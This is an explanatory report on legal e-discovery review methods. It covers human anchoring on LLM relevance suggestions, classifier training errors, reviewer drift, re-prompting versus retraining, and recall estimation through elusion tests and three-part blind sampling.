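Researchers who evaluate search engines face the same problem when people check a model's relevance labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls it the rubber-stamp effect. It cites several experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer before judging were significantly more likely to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. It adds that fatigue and repetition can lead assessors to agree passively instead of checking. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment on this point.

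*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on older research centred on software that advises doctors. That research found that people skip independent checks more often when they are under mental strain, as they are in many document reviews. The paper also argues that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment on a non-legal task, asking 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts with no help, and other groups of five labelled the same excerpts after seeing suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Some versions identified the suggestions as coming from AI, and others highlighted the suggested labels in advance. The researchers repeated part of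 the experiment on another 200 excerpts.

The workers' labels moved strongly towards the model's. When Schroeder and colleagues used those labels to grade the model, its measured performance rose significantly, although the model had not changed. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. In most versions, people who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as everyone else, so inattention alone doesn't explain the shift in their labels.

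Themes are more open to interpretation than most requests for production, and online workers are not lawyers. The experiment is most relevant to documents whose relevance is arguable, where a reviewer has no decisive fact to weigh against the model's suggestion.

Worledge and colleagues got a more encouraging result with 66 law students. They trained the students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to check default-judgment requests with or without an AI assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gave an explanation with quotations highlighted in the original file. Across 204 case reviews in each group, accuracy averaged about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, and students who had it spent 26% less time on each requirement.

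The students with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of its mistakes. On one requirement, whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, they rejected 94% of the defective cases, compared with 61% for the unaided students, though this comparison is based on only 18 defects.

These results do not show that a team should reveal the model's reasons for disputed documents. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so a student who copied every recommendation would also have beaten the unaided group. Copying will probably work less well on disputed documents, which exclude the easy ones that the model and the reviewer both got right.

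The questions were also more factual than most responsiveness decisions. The annotators marked only 11 of the 8,400 answers in the answer key "unclear". A quoted date can settle when a debtor last paid, but reviewers may still disagree about whether an email is a complaint after reading the quoted sentence. Cameron credits Grossman with observing that a citation shows the software consulted the right document, not that it interpreted the document correctly. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), which had models extract passages to support their relevance labels, concludes that relying heavily on automated assessment remains risky.

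Language models also tend to overrate relevance. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) found that models judging search results labelled documents relevant more readily than people did, so their "non-relevant" labels were fairly reliable but their "relevant" labels were more often wrong. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found similar overrating across several models, though less in yes-or-no judgements than in graded ones. Passage length and words repeated from the query both influenced the labels. If review tools behave the same way, a one-sided second look like Redgrave's shows the expert persuasive reasons for the labels most likely to be wrong.

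The form of the explanation matters too. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on incorrect recommendations, while explanations that helped people check the evidence reduced that reliance. Their own assistant had to find each quotation in the file before using it. None of these experiments compared showing reasons at the start with showing them after a recorded decision. We can only infer that waiting is better from how strongly early suggestions sway people, but waiting takes little effort and preserves an independent answer.

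### A procedure for the second reading

A team can protect the second reading in six steps:

1. Draw documents from both kinds of conflict and both kinds of agreement, and shuffle them. A batch of 300 might contain 100 documents that only the classifier selected, 100 that only the reviewers accepted, 50 that both accepted and 50 that both rejected. If every document came from the same kind of conflict, the reader could work out both hidden labels from that fact alone.
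2. Give the batch to a lawyer who neither coded the documents before nor wrote the prompt. Supply the protocol, the attachments and the rest of the email thread, but hide all earlier coding, scores and reasons.
3. Have the lawyer record "responsive", "non-responsive" or "arguable" with a one-line reason, then lock the entry.
4. Reveal the classifier's label and the passages it cited, and only then its explanation. Do this for agreements as well as conflicts, and include the best case against each label. Relativity's documentation describes an aiR field called "consideration" that serves this purpose, listing assumptions or missing facts that could reverse the prediction.
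5. Record any new decision beside the locked one, never over it. Log who changed it, when, what they had seen and why.
6. Send every changed document to another lawyer, who sees only the document and the protocol. This supplies the independent check that the Redgrave experiment lacked.

The reason recorded in the log helps show whether a reviewer corrected a mistake or was persuaded by the model. Suppose the lawyer at the pump company first rejects the email asking "is the charging thing back?" and accepts it after reading the model's explanation. If the lawyer's reason is "I missed the earlier message, which names the pump's battery," anyone can verify it. A reason like "The explanation is convincing" can't be verified, and may mean that the protocol needs a rule on whether a question can count as a complaint.

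Dietz and colleagues also suggest planting wrong labels among the real ones and rewarding assessors who catch them, a test adapted from security work. In a document review, the team could take documents that several lawyers had independently coded the same way and attach a plausible argument for the opposite answer. If the reviewing lawyer changes a correct decision to match the argument, that is evidence of persuasion. The team should keep the planted labels in a separate copy so that none reaches the production.

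Reading 300 documents blind takes five hours at 60 documents an hour, and the later steps add to that. This is practical for a sample but perhaps not for thousands of documents. If the sample shows that the lawyer rarely follows bad advice, the team could show the cited passages from the start when it re-reviews the rest, and gain some speed as the law students did. To measure the classifier, the team should still use the locked blind decisions, weighted by the size of each group, because the later decisions reflect the classifier's influence.

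## Handling reviewer mistakes and changes of standard in what the classifier learns

Correcting a coding changes what the party produces and may also change the classifier. A trained classifier learns what a request covers only from the codings people give it, so one reviewer's mistake can affect documents that the reviewer never opened. The harm depends mainly on whether reviewers make the same mistake across similar documents.

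### How a wrong coding enters training

Suppose a reviewer for the pump manufacturer rejects an email complaining that the battery died overnight. In logistic regression, one of two types of classifier that Grossman and Cormack described as state of the art for TAR in 2020, the mistake spreads in four steps:

1. The software breaks the email into features, such as words and word fragments, and stores them with the label "non-responsive".
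2. It gives every feature a weight, choosing the weights that best reproduce all the labels so far. The mistaken label slightly lowers the weights of "battery" and "died".
3. It adds up the weights of the features in each unread document and turns the total into a score. Other battery complaints now score slightly lower.
4. In continuous active learning, those complaints move down the queue. Reviewers reach them later, or never if the review stops first.

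A single mistake usually has little effect at step 2, because the weights depend on all the coded documents. Suppose reviewers accept seven of ten almost identical complaints and carelessly reject the other three. The classifier cannot distinguish between the ten, so it gives them all the same fairly high score despite the three mistakes. But if reviewers misread the protocol and reject nine of the ten, all ten get a low score, including the one coded correctly.

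The same point holds more generally. Let *p* be the true chance that a document with certain features is responsive. Reviewers miss a share *m* of the responsive documents and wrongly accept a share *f* of the others, at random. The share of such documents that they code responsive is then:

share coded responsive = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*p*

As long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, this share rises with *p*, so a classifier with enough examples will still rank the documents in the right order, but its scores will be off. If *m* is 30% and *f* is 1%, a document that is certain to be responsive scores only 0.70, and a document needs a true chance of 0.71 to score 0.5. This matters little to a team that works down the ranking, but a team that produces only the documents scoring above 0.5 could miss many responsive ones.

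The ranking itself goes wrong if *m* differs between subjects. Suppose reviewers miss 90% of responsive documents about the pump's charger but 10% of those on other subjects. A charger email that is certainly responsive scores 0.10, while an email on another subject with a 15% chance of being responsive scores 0.14 and ranks above it.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 labelled documents, describes errors of this second kind. The labels were often wrong in the same direction because nobody had specified where one category ended and the next began. A model trained on them learned the mistaken convention and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence. Comparing the labels with a model's predictions, as error-detection software does, therefore could not establish the error rate, and people had to review the documents. For the same reason, a list of high-scoring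 documents that reviewers rejected may not reveal a misreading that the whole team shares.

### Few expert trainers or many ordinary ones

Because a classifier trained on bad coding gives bad results, some lawyers have concluded that only experts should train one. In *Less Is More*, a 2013 series of blog posts, Losey argued for as few trainers as possible, ideally one subject-matter expert. Losey believed that early errors lead to more errors as the classifier learns, and that contract lawyers often lack the knowledge to recognise subtle evidence, so even a team that codes consistently may be consistently wrong.

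Losey's main evidence came from searching the same Enron emails twice, months apart, for documents about involuntary dismissals. His two sets of codings overlapped by 77%, compared with 16% for the contract reviewers in the Verizon study. This shows that one lawyer can be fairly consistent, as the Virginia archivist also was, but Losey did not test whether a consistent trainer produces a better classifier. He found 597 relevant documents with one search method and 376 with the other, so using the same trainer did not guarantee a similar result.

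Grossman and Cormack attribute the fear of cascading errors to an older and weaker classifier, nearest neighbour. It gives each document the label of the most similar training example, so one mislabelled example can pass its label to every document that resembles it. Logistic regression spreads the influence over all the training examples. Grossman and Cormack found no evidence to justify "heroic efforts" to agree on training labels, and advised lawyers to spend the time on measuring recall and precision properly.

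Their best support comes from a simulation in Cormack and Grossman's 2017 study. The simulation ran continuous active learning on 49 search topics, took the reviewer's decisions from the codings of two of Voorhees's retired analysts in turn, and measured the results against a third analyst's coding. In the last row of the table, the other of these two analysts settled conflicts between the reviewer and the ranking.

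| Averages over 98 runs | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads the whole collection | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| Everything the classifier put in front of the reviewer | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| Only what the reviewer then accepted | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| Conflicts settled by the other analyst | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

Reviewers who recognised little more than half of the relevant documents still trained a classifier that found 94% of them. On one topic that Cormack and Grossman call representative, two analysts had 34% and 59% recall, yet the classifiers they trained found relevant documents at nearly the same pace. The reviewers' mistakes hardly affected the search, but they reduced final recall to 55% because each wrong rejection removed a relevant document. An expert's time may therefore be better spent checking decisions than coding training examples.

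Reaching 94% meant reading about 16 irrelevant documents for every relevant one, and that much reading can hide a weaker ranking. In *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy* (2013), William Webber and Jeremy Pickens measured that weakness with codings from the same analysts. If someone other than the authoritative assessor trained the classifier, a team had to read 25% further down the ranking, on average, to find as many relevant documents. Sorting documents into relevant and non-relevant suffered more than ranking did, as one would expect from the algebra.

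That extra reading can still be cheaper than using an expert. Suppose training takes 2,000 codings, or 40 hours at 50 documents an hour, and the team would then read 20,000 documents from an expert-trained ranking. If contract lawyers do the training instead, the team must read 25,000, and the extra 5,000 take 100 hours. Expert training therefore uses 40 hours of the expert's time in place of 140 hours of contract lawyers' time, so it is cheaper only if the expert's hourly rate is less than three and a half times a contract lawyer's.

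Planted errors also seem to do limited damage. *The Impact of Incorrect Training Sets and Rolling Collections on Technology-Assisted Review* (Scholtes, 2013) reports that recall fell by only 3–5% when up to 25% of the training documents were wrong, provided there were enough examples. But the classifiers lost up to 50% of their quality on completely new documents that arrived after training.

In a comment under the second part of Losey's *Less Is More* (2013), Cormack summed up the effect of training errors as "not much", citing Scholtes's paper and another from the same workshop, *Soft Labeling for Multi-Pass Document Review*, by Cheng, Jones and colleagues. The second paper fits that summary less well, because Cheng and colleagues warn that a model trained on conflicting codings will spread the confusion across the whole review. They propose keeping both the first reviewer's coding and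 the checker's, combined into a label between 0 and 1.

In tests on eight mock requests, Cheng and colleagues got the best classifiers when they only partly corrected the first reviewer's mistakes in the training labels. A document that the first reviewer accepted and the checker rejected kept a label of 0.75, closer to responsive than not, while one that the first reviewer rejected and the checker accepted got 0.9. A likely reason, which Webber gave Losey, is that documents wrongly marked relevant often share vocabulary with relevant ones. Cheng and colleagues chose these weights from results on the same eight requests, and they do not recommend them as fixed settings.

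Webber also described three situations in which training errors would do serious harm, while admitting that they were somewhat speculative. The trainers might not know a specialised vocabulary that marks relevant documents. If engineers at the pump company called the battery "the brick", for example, reviewers who did not know the nickname would reject every email that used it. The trainers might also have a systematically wrong idea of relevance, or they might reject so many relevant documents that the classifier gives the relevant vocabulary little weight.

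A comment under Losey's third post illustrates the last of these situations with ten documents containing the word "fraud". The commenter writes that if reviewers code five responsive and five non-responsive, the word gives the classifier no information. That is true only if reviewers also code about half of the other training documents responsive. If they code 2% of the others responsive, a document containing "fraud" is 25 times as likely to be coded responsive as one without it, so even very inconsistent coding can leave a useful signal.

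The evidence on scattered mistakes favours Grossman and Cormack, though they have a commercial interest in showing that their method tolerates ordinary reviewers. But the experiments used trained analysts or errors that researchers planted, and neither resembles a team that has misunderstood the case. Losey's concern about knowledge is stronger than his concern about cascades. An expert can address it by writing the protocol, explaining the jargon and checking samples, without coding every training document.

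### A classifier that agrees with the expert more than its trainers do

If reviewers' scattered mistakes average out, a classifier could agree with the expert more often than the reviewers who trained it. On the ten battery complaints, the reviewers matched the expert on seven, and a classifier trained on their codings would match on all ten.

Cormack and Grossman's S-CAL result on the opioid documents may be an example. The classifier's overlap with the expert was 0.361, compared with 0.322 for the contract lawyers who trained it. They call this consistent with earlier results from *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), which used documents from a lawsuit over an insurer's collapse.

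The difference is only about four documents in the expert's sample, which could easily be luck. The 0.361 overlap comes from the cutoff where estimated recall equals estimated precision. At that cutoff, S-CAL selects about as many documents as its trainers would call responsive, which was about 120 in the expert's sample. With an overlap of 0.361, those 120 would include about 51 of the expert's 73 responsive documents, compared with the 47 that the contract lawyers found.

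The comparison was possible only because the expert's coding was independent of the training. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues warn that parties in litigation often use the same coding decisions to train a system, decide when to stop and measure the result. If the opioid study had used the contract lawyers' coding as the reference, every mistake of theirs that S-CAL corrected would have counted as an error by S-CAL.

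### Barristers who lost track of the rule

A large Irish lawsuit shows how good reviewers can develop systematic errors. The administrators of a defunct insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion and had to search more than 300 million documents. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a 2024 workshop paper by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes how experienced barristers behaved during 18 months of tests with a budget of about €3 million.

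The team grouped 70 requests into ten broad categories. Barristers worked in pairs after the same briefing, and each also coded 10% of their partner's documents. Partners agreed on more than 80% of these shared documents in eight of twelve reviews, but agreement ranged from 56% to 97%. Two reviews of the same category had rates of 56% and 89%. These are raw agreement rates, so they also depend on how many of the documents were responsive.

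Some barristers drifted away from the rule. In one four-person review, three reviewers ran out of relevant documents, and each coded only 3% of their last batch relevant. The fourth, J, was still coding at least 86% of each batch relevant many batches later, and fell to 10% only at the very end. In the eight batches before J's rate began to drop, each holding at least 200 documents, J coded an average of 88% relevant, or at least 1,400 documents in total.

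Harbison and colleagues saw the same behaviour with different reviewers, categories and software. They say that some reviewers had forgotten the rule, while others had started to associate certain words with relevance, usually wrongly. The reviewers' briefing notes contained the correct rule throughout. Longer reviews seemed to make the problem worse. The shared documents revealed the drift quickly but did not stop it.

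Checks by more senior lawyers did not provide a firm standard either. In five reviews, solicitors who knew the case well recoded the shared documents, and they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. Many of the disagreements were also large. When pairs of reviewers graded documents on a four-point scale, they differed by at least two points on a fifth of the documents in one category.

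Harbison and colleagues end their paper by warning of "garbage in, garbage out", although two of them, Grossman and Cormack, wrote in 2017 that their results did not support that mantra. The two statements can both be right, because the 2017 simulation used codings by imperfect but competent analysts, while J produced more than a thousand codings that leaned the same way. However, Harbison and colleagues did not measure how the drift affected the classifier, so their warning is a reasonable inference rather than a finding.

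### Telling a new rule from a drifting reviewer

The meaning of "responsive" can also change for legitimate reasons. The lawyers may learn that "the brick" is a battery, the parties may agree to narrow a request, or a judge may rule on what it covers. Each of these creates a new rule with an effective date, and earlier codings may be outdated even though they were correct when reviewers made them. Drift has no effective date because the written rule stays the same while one or more people gradually apply it differently. A replacement reviewer may cause an abrupt change without any new rule, but it will appear only in that person's work.

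A reviewer's standard may drift partly because of the other documents being reviewed. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had people judge the same documents mixed in with different sets of others. They called 42% relevant when the other documents were ones the software had picked as likely to be relevant, and 54% when the others were random or ones the software was unsure about. As a review under continuous active learning runs out of relevant documents, its reviewers might therefore become more willing to call a document relevant.

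Harbison and colleagues had the opposite impression, that richer batches made barristers more willing to accept doubtful documents. The laboratory result is stronger evidence, because the barristers used two products that also differed in other ways. A team should still measure the direction of any drift in its own review rather than assume it.

One way is to compare overturn rates by week. In the constructed example below, a lawyer recodes 200 random documents from each of six weeks. The lawyer reviews all 1,200 in shuffled order under the current rule, so any change in the lawyer's own standard affects every week equally.

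| Week of the original coding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned, if a new rule began in week 4 | 12% | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Overturned, if reviewers are drifting | 4% | 5% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 13% |

A new rule raises the overturn rate for older codings, and the overturned documents concern one subject. Drift raises the rate for recent codings, often for a single reviewer. The team should calculate overturn rates separately for responsive and non-responsive codings. At the TREC 2009 rates of 28.8% and 2.6%, a batch coded 90% responsive would have an overturn rate of 26%, and a batch coded 10% responsive would have a rate of 5%. The overall rate would therefore fall steeply as the share of responsive codings fell during a review, even if nobody's standard changed.

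Repeated test documents give an earlier warning that a reviewer's standard is changing. Every two weeks, the team can add the same 40 documents, unmarked, to each reviewer's queue. After a new rule, all reviewers should change their answers on the few documents it covers. If one reviewer marks 14 of the 40 as relevant in March, 19 in April and 25 in May, that reviewer's standard is drifting. Near-duplicates work better than exact copies because people remember striking documents.

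A team can look for changes in reviewers' standard by saving the classifier's scores for the same 1,000 documents each time it retrains and checking for subjects whose scores rise or fall. Early in a review, scores move because the classifier is still learning. Later, a steady rise for one subject may mean that a reviewer has begun to accept more of it. Labels from a language model with an unchanged prompt and version make a steadier comparison, because reviewers' decisions can't alter them. If reviewers agree with those labels less over time on similar documents, their standard has probably moved.

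### Bringing old codings up to date

Suppose that on 1 March a judge rules that complaints about the pump's charger count as complaints about its battery. Reviewers have already coded 30,000 documents under the narrower reading. The team can deal with the change in five steps:

1. **Date the protocol.** Save the new version with a number, the time it took effect, the reason and a few example documents. Record which version applied to each coding.
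2. **Find the affected documents.** Search for "charger", "charging" and any nicknames, and add the matching email threads and near-duplicates. If a change only widens the request, documents already coded responsive can be left alone. If it only narrows the request, the non-responsive ones can.
3. **Recode them.** Start with a random sample to see how many codings change.
4. **Retrain the classifier or rewrite the prompt.** Then compare the new labels with the old ones.
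5. **Replace outdated test sets.** Recode the test documents that the new rule affects, and add a sample of any documents that have arrived since.

In this example, the search finds 900 documents about the charger, all coded non-responsive. A lawyer recodes 300 chosen at random and changes 120 (40%) to responsive, so about 360 of the 900 need changing, with a 95% interval of roughly 320 to 400. The lawyer has already corrected 120, which leaves about 240 among the 600 unread documents. Reading those 600 would take 10 to 12 hours, compared with 500 to 600 hours to reread all 30,000 documents. The team should read all 600 because about 40% of the codings are wrong.

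The search may also have missed charger documents among the other 29,100. If a lawyer reads 300 of those at random and changes none, as many as 1% of the 29,100, or about 290 documents, could still need changing. That is nearly as many as the search found. A random sample ten times larger would lower the limit to about 30 documents but take 50 to 60 hours. A quicker method would be to retrain the classifier on the corrected charger documents, rank the 29,100 and read from the top until the changes stop.

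The 360 outdated codings are only 1.2% of the 30,000, far below the 25% that Scholtes's classifiers tolerated. They would still do damage, because they all concern one subject and err in the same direction. If reviewers code another 100 charger documents under the new rule and mark 40 responsive, but nobody corrects the earlier ones, the classifier learns from 1,000 charger documents of which 4% are marked responsive, when the correct share is 40%. Blending old and new codings, as Cheng and colleagues propose for disputes between reviewers, would be a mistake here because the old codings follow a standard that the judge has replaced.

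A test set labelled under the old rule would not reveal the problem. Suppose the team measures its classifier on 1,500 random documents, 150 of them responsive under the old rule, and the classifier finds 120 of those, for a recall of 80%. About 45 of the 1,500 will concern the charger, and the ruling makes about 18 of those responsive. If the classifier finds none of the 18, its recall is 120 out of 168, or 71%, but the old labels still give 80%.

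Fixed test sets have other weaknesses. Catalyst, a vendor whose continuous-learning software did not use them, cites Losey's objections that lawyers code the sets before they know the case well and that the sets may not represent the collection. Catalyst adds that the sets go out of date as new documents arrive. Catalyst was defending its own product, but the objections are sound, and each is a reason to renew a test set during a long review.

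Drift needs a different fix because no single date separates the good codings from the bad. The team can sample backwards through the reviewer's batches until the overturn rate returns to normal, then recode everything after that point. It can leave those codings out of training until it has recoded them. The reviewer also needs a new briefing and further checks, since the barristers drifted even with the correct rule in front of them.

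### Retraining or re-prompting

A trained classifier and a prompted one take in a new rule in different ways.

| | Retraining | Re-prompting |
|---|---|---|
| What people change | The codings of affected documents | The wording of the instructions |
| Examples needed | Enough corrected ones to replace the old pattern | None to state the rule, some to find wording that works |
| Computing | Seconds for S-CAL on the opioid documents | Another run over every document the change might affect |
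| Typical failure | Uncorrected codings hold the subject's scores down | A new sentence changes labels on other subjects |

Re-prompting is faster than retraining when a change is easy to state. Adding "complaints about the charger count as complaints about the battery" to the prompt takes a minute, but a trained classifier needs dozens of recoded examples to learn the same rule. Retraining suits distinctions that lawyers can recognise but struggle to put into words. With either method, the team still has to recode the 900 documents if people's codings determine what goes into the production.

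A prompt is also the extreme case of having few trainers. One person writes it and the model applies it to every document, so there are no correct codings to offset a mistake in the wording. The expert should therefore approve the new wording and several borderline examples before the model runs.

To find side effects, the team can run the old and new prompts on 1,000 random documents and read every document whose label changes. Suppose 40 labels change, 25 of them on charger documents and 15 on other subjects. Those 15 changes may come from the new sentence or from the model's ordinary variation between runs. If running the old prompt a second time also changes about 15 labels, the new sentence is probably harmless.

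The bigger danger is fitting the prompt to the documents used to test it. A sentence added to fix one mistake may describe that document without stating the rule, so Emory and colleagues would hide the control set from the prompt writer. Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness*, identified the related problem of testing a classifier repeatedly during a review.

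Repeated testing can mislead even a prompt writer who never sees the test documents. If ten versions of a prompt each have a true recall of 75% and are tested on a set with 100 responsive documents, any one version has about a 15% chance of scoring 80% or more by luck. If the ten results were independent, there would be an 80% chance that at least one version scored that high, and the highest score would average about 82%. Versions of the same prompt tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but the highest score still overstates recall.

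The same thing can happen with a trained classifier if a team keeps retraining until it passes. A team can guard against this by using separate sets of documents for writing the prompt, choosing between versions and running the final test, and by opening the final set only once. If the chosen version fails, the team can use those documents to improve the prompt, but it needs a new sample for the next test. At 10% richness, finding another 100 responsive documents means coding about 1,000, which takes a lawyer 17 to 20 hours, so a team has good reason to settle the wording before it opens the final set.

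## Estimating recall when reviewers and the classifier both miss documents

After correcting its codings and adjusting the classifier, a team has to estimate how much the whole process missed, and intuition is a poor guide. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which may have made the searches look better than they were. To estimate recall, someone has to read a sample of the documents the review left out, and the estimate depends heavily on which of those documents are sampled.

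### The elusion test

Many teams that use continuous active learning rely on the *elusion test*. They draw a random sample from the null set, have someone read it, and scale up the share found responsive to the whole null set:

estimated recall = documents coded responsive / (documents coded responsive + elusion × size of null set)

Suppose reviewers coded 8,000 documents responsive and left 100,000 unread. If 20 of 1,000 sampled unread documents turn out to be responsive, the unread documents include about 2,000 responsive ones, and estimated recall is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%.

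The formula leaves out the documents that reviewers read and rejected. It therefore assumes that every document the reviewers accepted was responsive and that every document they rejected was not. The e-discovery consultant Douglas Forrest sets out these assumptions in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. Wrong acceptances inflate the number of documents found, and the calculation omits wrong rejections. Both mistakes make recall look higher than it was.

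If reviewers read every document in a collection, the null set is empty, and the formula gives 100% recall even if they miscode many relevant documents. The elusion test covers less of the process as people read more of the collection.

The test also depends on who reads the sample. The readers are often the original reviewers, who know that the sample comes from the null set and that the review is nearly over. Harbison and colleagues point out that these readers have a reason to mark as few documents as possible as relevant, because each one lowers the recall figure. They may apply a stricter standard than they used in the review, even without meaning to.

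### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A US magistrate judge's order, Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a broader test. Maura Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master to help manage the case, also signed it. The test has six steps:

1. Divide the collection into documents that the review identified as responsive, documents that a person coded non-responsive, and documents that nobody read because the classifier excluded them. Privileged documents count in the first group if they are responsive. Attachments to responsive documents count only if they are responsive themselves.
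2. Draw 500 random documents from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third.
3. Mix the 3,000 documents together and remove any sign of their group or earlier coding.
4. Have a subject-matter expert code them all. The expert may have worked on the original review, as long as this coding is blind.
5. Give the other side and the special master a table of the 3,000 documents showing each one's group and the expert's coding, the recall estimate, and a copy of every responsive, unprivileged document that the review had missed.
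6. Discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If it is not, continue reviewing and repeat the test as needed. The special master settles any dispute, and the parties can then go to the judge.

The calculation estimates how many responsive documents are in each group:

found = size of first group × responsive documents in its sample / 500

wrongly rejected = size of second group × responsive documents in its sample / 500

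never read = size of third group × responsive documents in its sample / 2,000

estimated recall = found / (found + wrongly rejected + never read)

A party that reviews everything by hand must also take the test, with 2,500 documents from the rejected group instead of the 500 and 2,000. The order therefore doesn't accept manual review by itself as proof of quality.

According to the order, a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a review may be adequate below that range or inadequate above it, depending on how many documents it missed and what they contain. The estimate comes from comparing the review with one expert's blind coding, and even careful people often disagree about which documents are responsive, so the range is lower than readers might expect.

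The order's estimate covers only the documents left after any search terms and other filters, so end-to-end recall will be lower if those filters discarded responsive documents.

### One review, two recall estimates

Forrest compares the two methods on an invented collection of five million documents. The table adds a 95% interval for each estimate and corrects two totals that ACEDS misprinted as 640 and 530,000.

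| | Coded responsive | Coded non-responsive | Never read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated responsive | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |
| 95% interval | 218,000–231,000 | 268,000–333,000 | 59,000–108,000 | |

The elusion test uses only the unread sample and gives a recall of 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. The three-part sample gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

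Nearly all of the gap comes from the rejected documents. Correcting only the wrong acceptances would lower the 76% to 74%, while correcting only the wrong rejections would lower it to 40%.

A margin of error shows how far an estimate might be off because of which documents were sampled. It does not account for a mistaken assumption in the formula. At the usual 95% confidence level, the elusion test's recall estimate ranges from about 70% to 81%, and the three-part estimate from about 35% to 40%. The ranges are far apart, so a larger sample would not reconcile the two methods. Even if an expert read all four million unread documents and found exactly 80,000 responsive ones, the elusion test would still give 76%.

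Lawyers can also misread the margin of error quoted for an elusion test, because it applies to the share of the null set that is responsive, not to recall. Here that share is 2%, give or take about 0.6 points, and that uncertainty moves recall by almost six points either way.

In this example, 40% of the documents that reviewers rejected were responsive, which is severe. If the figure were 5%, the three-part sample would give 66% recall, only ten points below the elusion test's estimate. But a team that ran only the elusion test would get 76% in both cases. Forrest suggests several causes of such gaps, including changes in the instructions, turnover among reviewers, and the late addition of documents unlike the earlier ones.

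### A tool that reported 100%

The opioid study shows the same problem in a real collection. The active-learning tool's estimate of recall was 100%, because a sample of its null set contained no responsive documents. The expert's blind sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. Redgrave, quoted by ACEDS, explains that the 100% describes what the software discarded, while the 64% describes the whole process, including the contract lawyers' decisions.

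The published recall and precision, together with Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis, are enough to reconstruct roughly where the documents in the expert's sample ended up.

| Outcome in the active-learning review | Documents in the sample | Responsive according to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | about 120 | 47 |
| Reviewers rejected | about 645 | 24 |
| Null set | about 235 | 2 |

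Fewer than 4% of the documents that reviewers rejected were responsive, but those 24 documents were a third of all responsive documents. The elusion formula gives 120 / (120 + 2), or 98%, even with the expert's decisions on the null set, so a biased reader of that set does not explain the gap. The formula still counts all 120 accepted documents as responsive, although the expert agreed with only 47, and ignores the 24 wrong rejections.

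Reviewers' decisions also train the classifier, so wrongly rejecting one document may leave similar relevant ones in the null set. An elusion test, which samples that set, could find them, but not if the person reading the sample misunderstands the protocol in the same way as the reviewers.

Cameron stresses that the team had used a long-established check correctly, and concludes that validation has to cover people and software together. Redgrave likewise attributes the 64% to the reviewers, the vendor's quality control and the calibration process as well as the algorithm.

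### Ten barristers and two tools

The largest set of comparisons comes from the Irish insurance lawsuit. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) had ten barristers review a collection of 169,000 documents against ten grouped requests. The barristers reviewed each request once with Grossman and Cormack's CAL software and once with a leading commercial tool, which ACEDS identifies as Relativity's. The plan was to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

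An independent reviewer then coded a blind sample for each of six requests. The sampling plan had ten groups of 400 documents, divided by which tool had found them and how the barristers had coded them, plus 1,600 documents that neither tool had put forward. The researchers also ran the provider's recommended elusion test on the commercial tool. The original reviewers read the elusion sample, and then an independent reviewer read it. The lawsuit settled before the team could draw blind samples for the other four requests.

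Harbison and colleagues reported results from the same project, so the table gives both sets of blind-sample figures.

| Request | Blind sample, O'Halloran and colleagues | Blind sample, Harbison and colleagues | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% | 40% | 32% |
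| 7 | 42% | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 59% | 91% | 40% |

O'Halloran and colleagues highlight five requests on which the original reviewers' elusion test gave a higher figure than the blind sample, by 16 to 36 points. ACEDS repeats these five gaps. Neither paper discusses request 4, where the elusion test gave a figure 14 points lower. The papers disagree about request 3, where the gap is 20 points in one and 1 point in the other, and neither explains the difference. On requests 1, 5, 7 and 9, however, the elusion test was at least 15 points higher in both papers.

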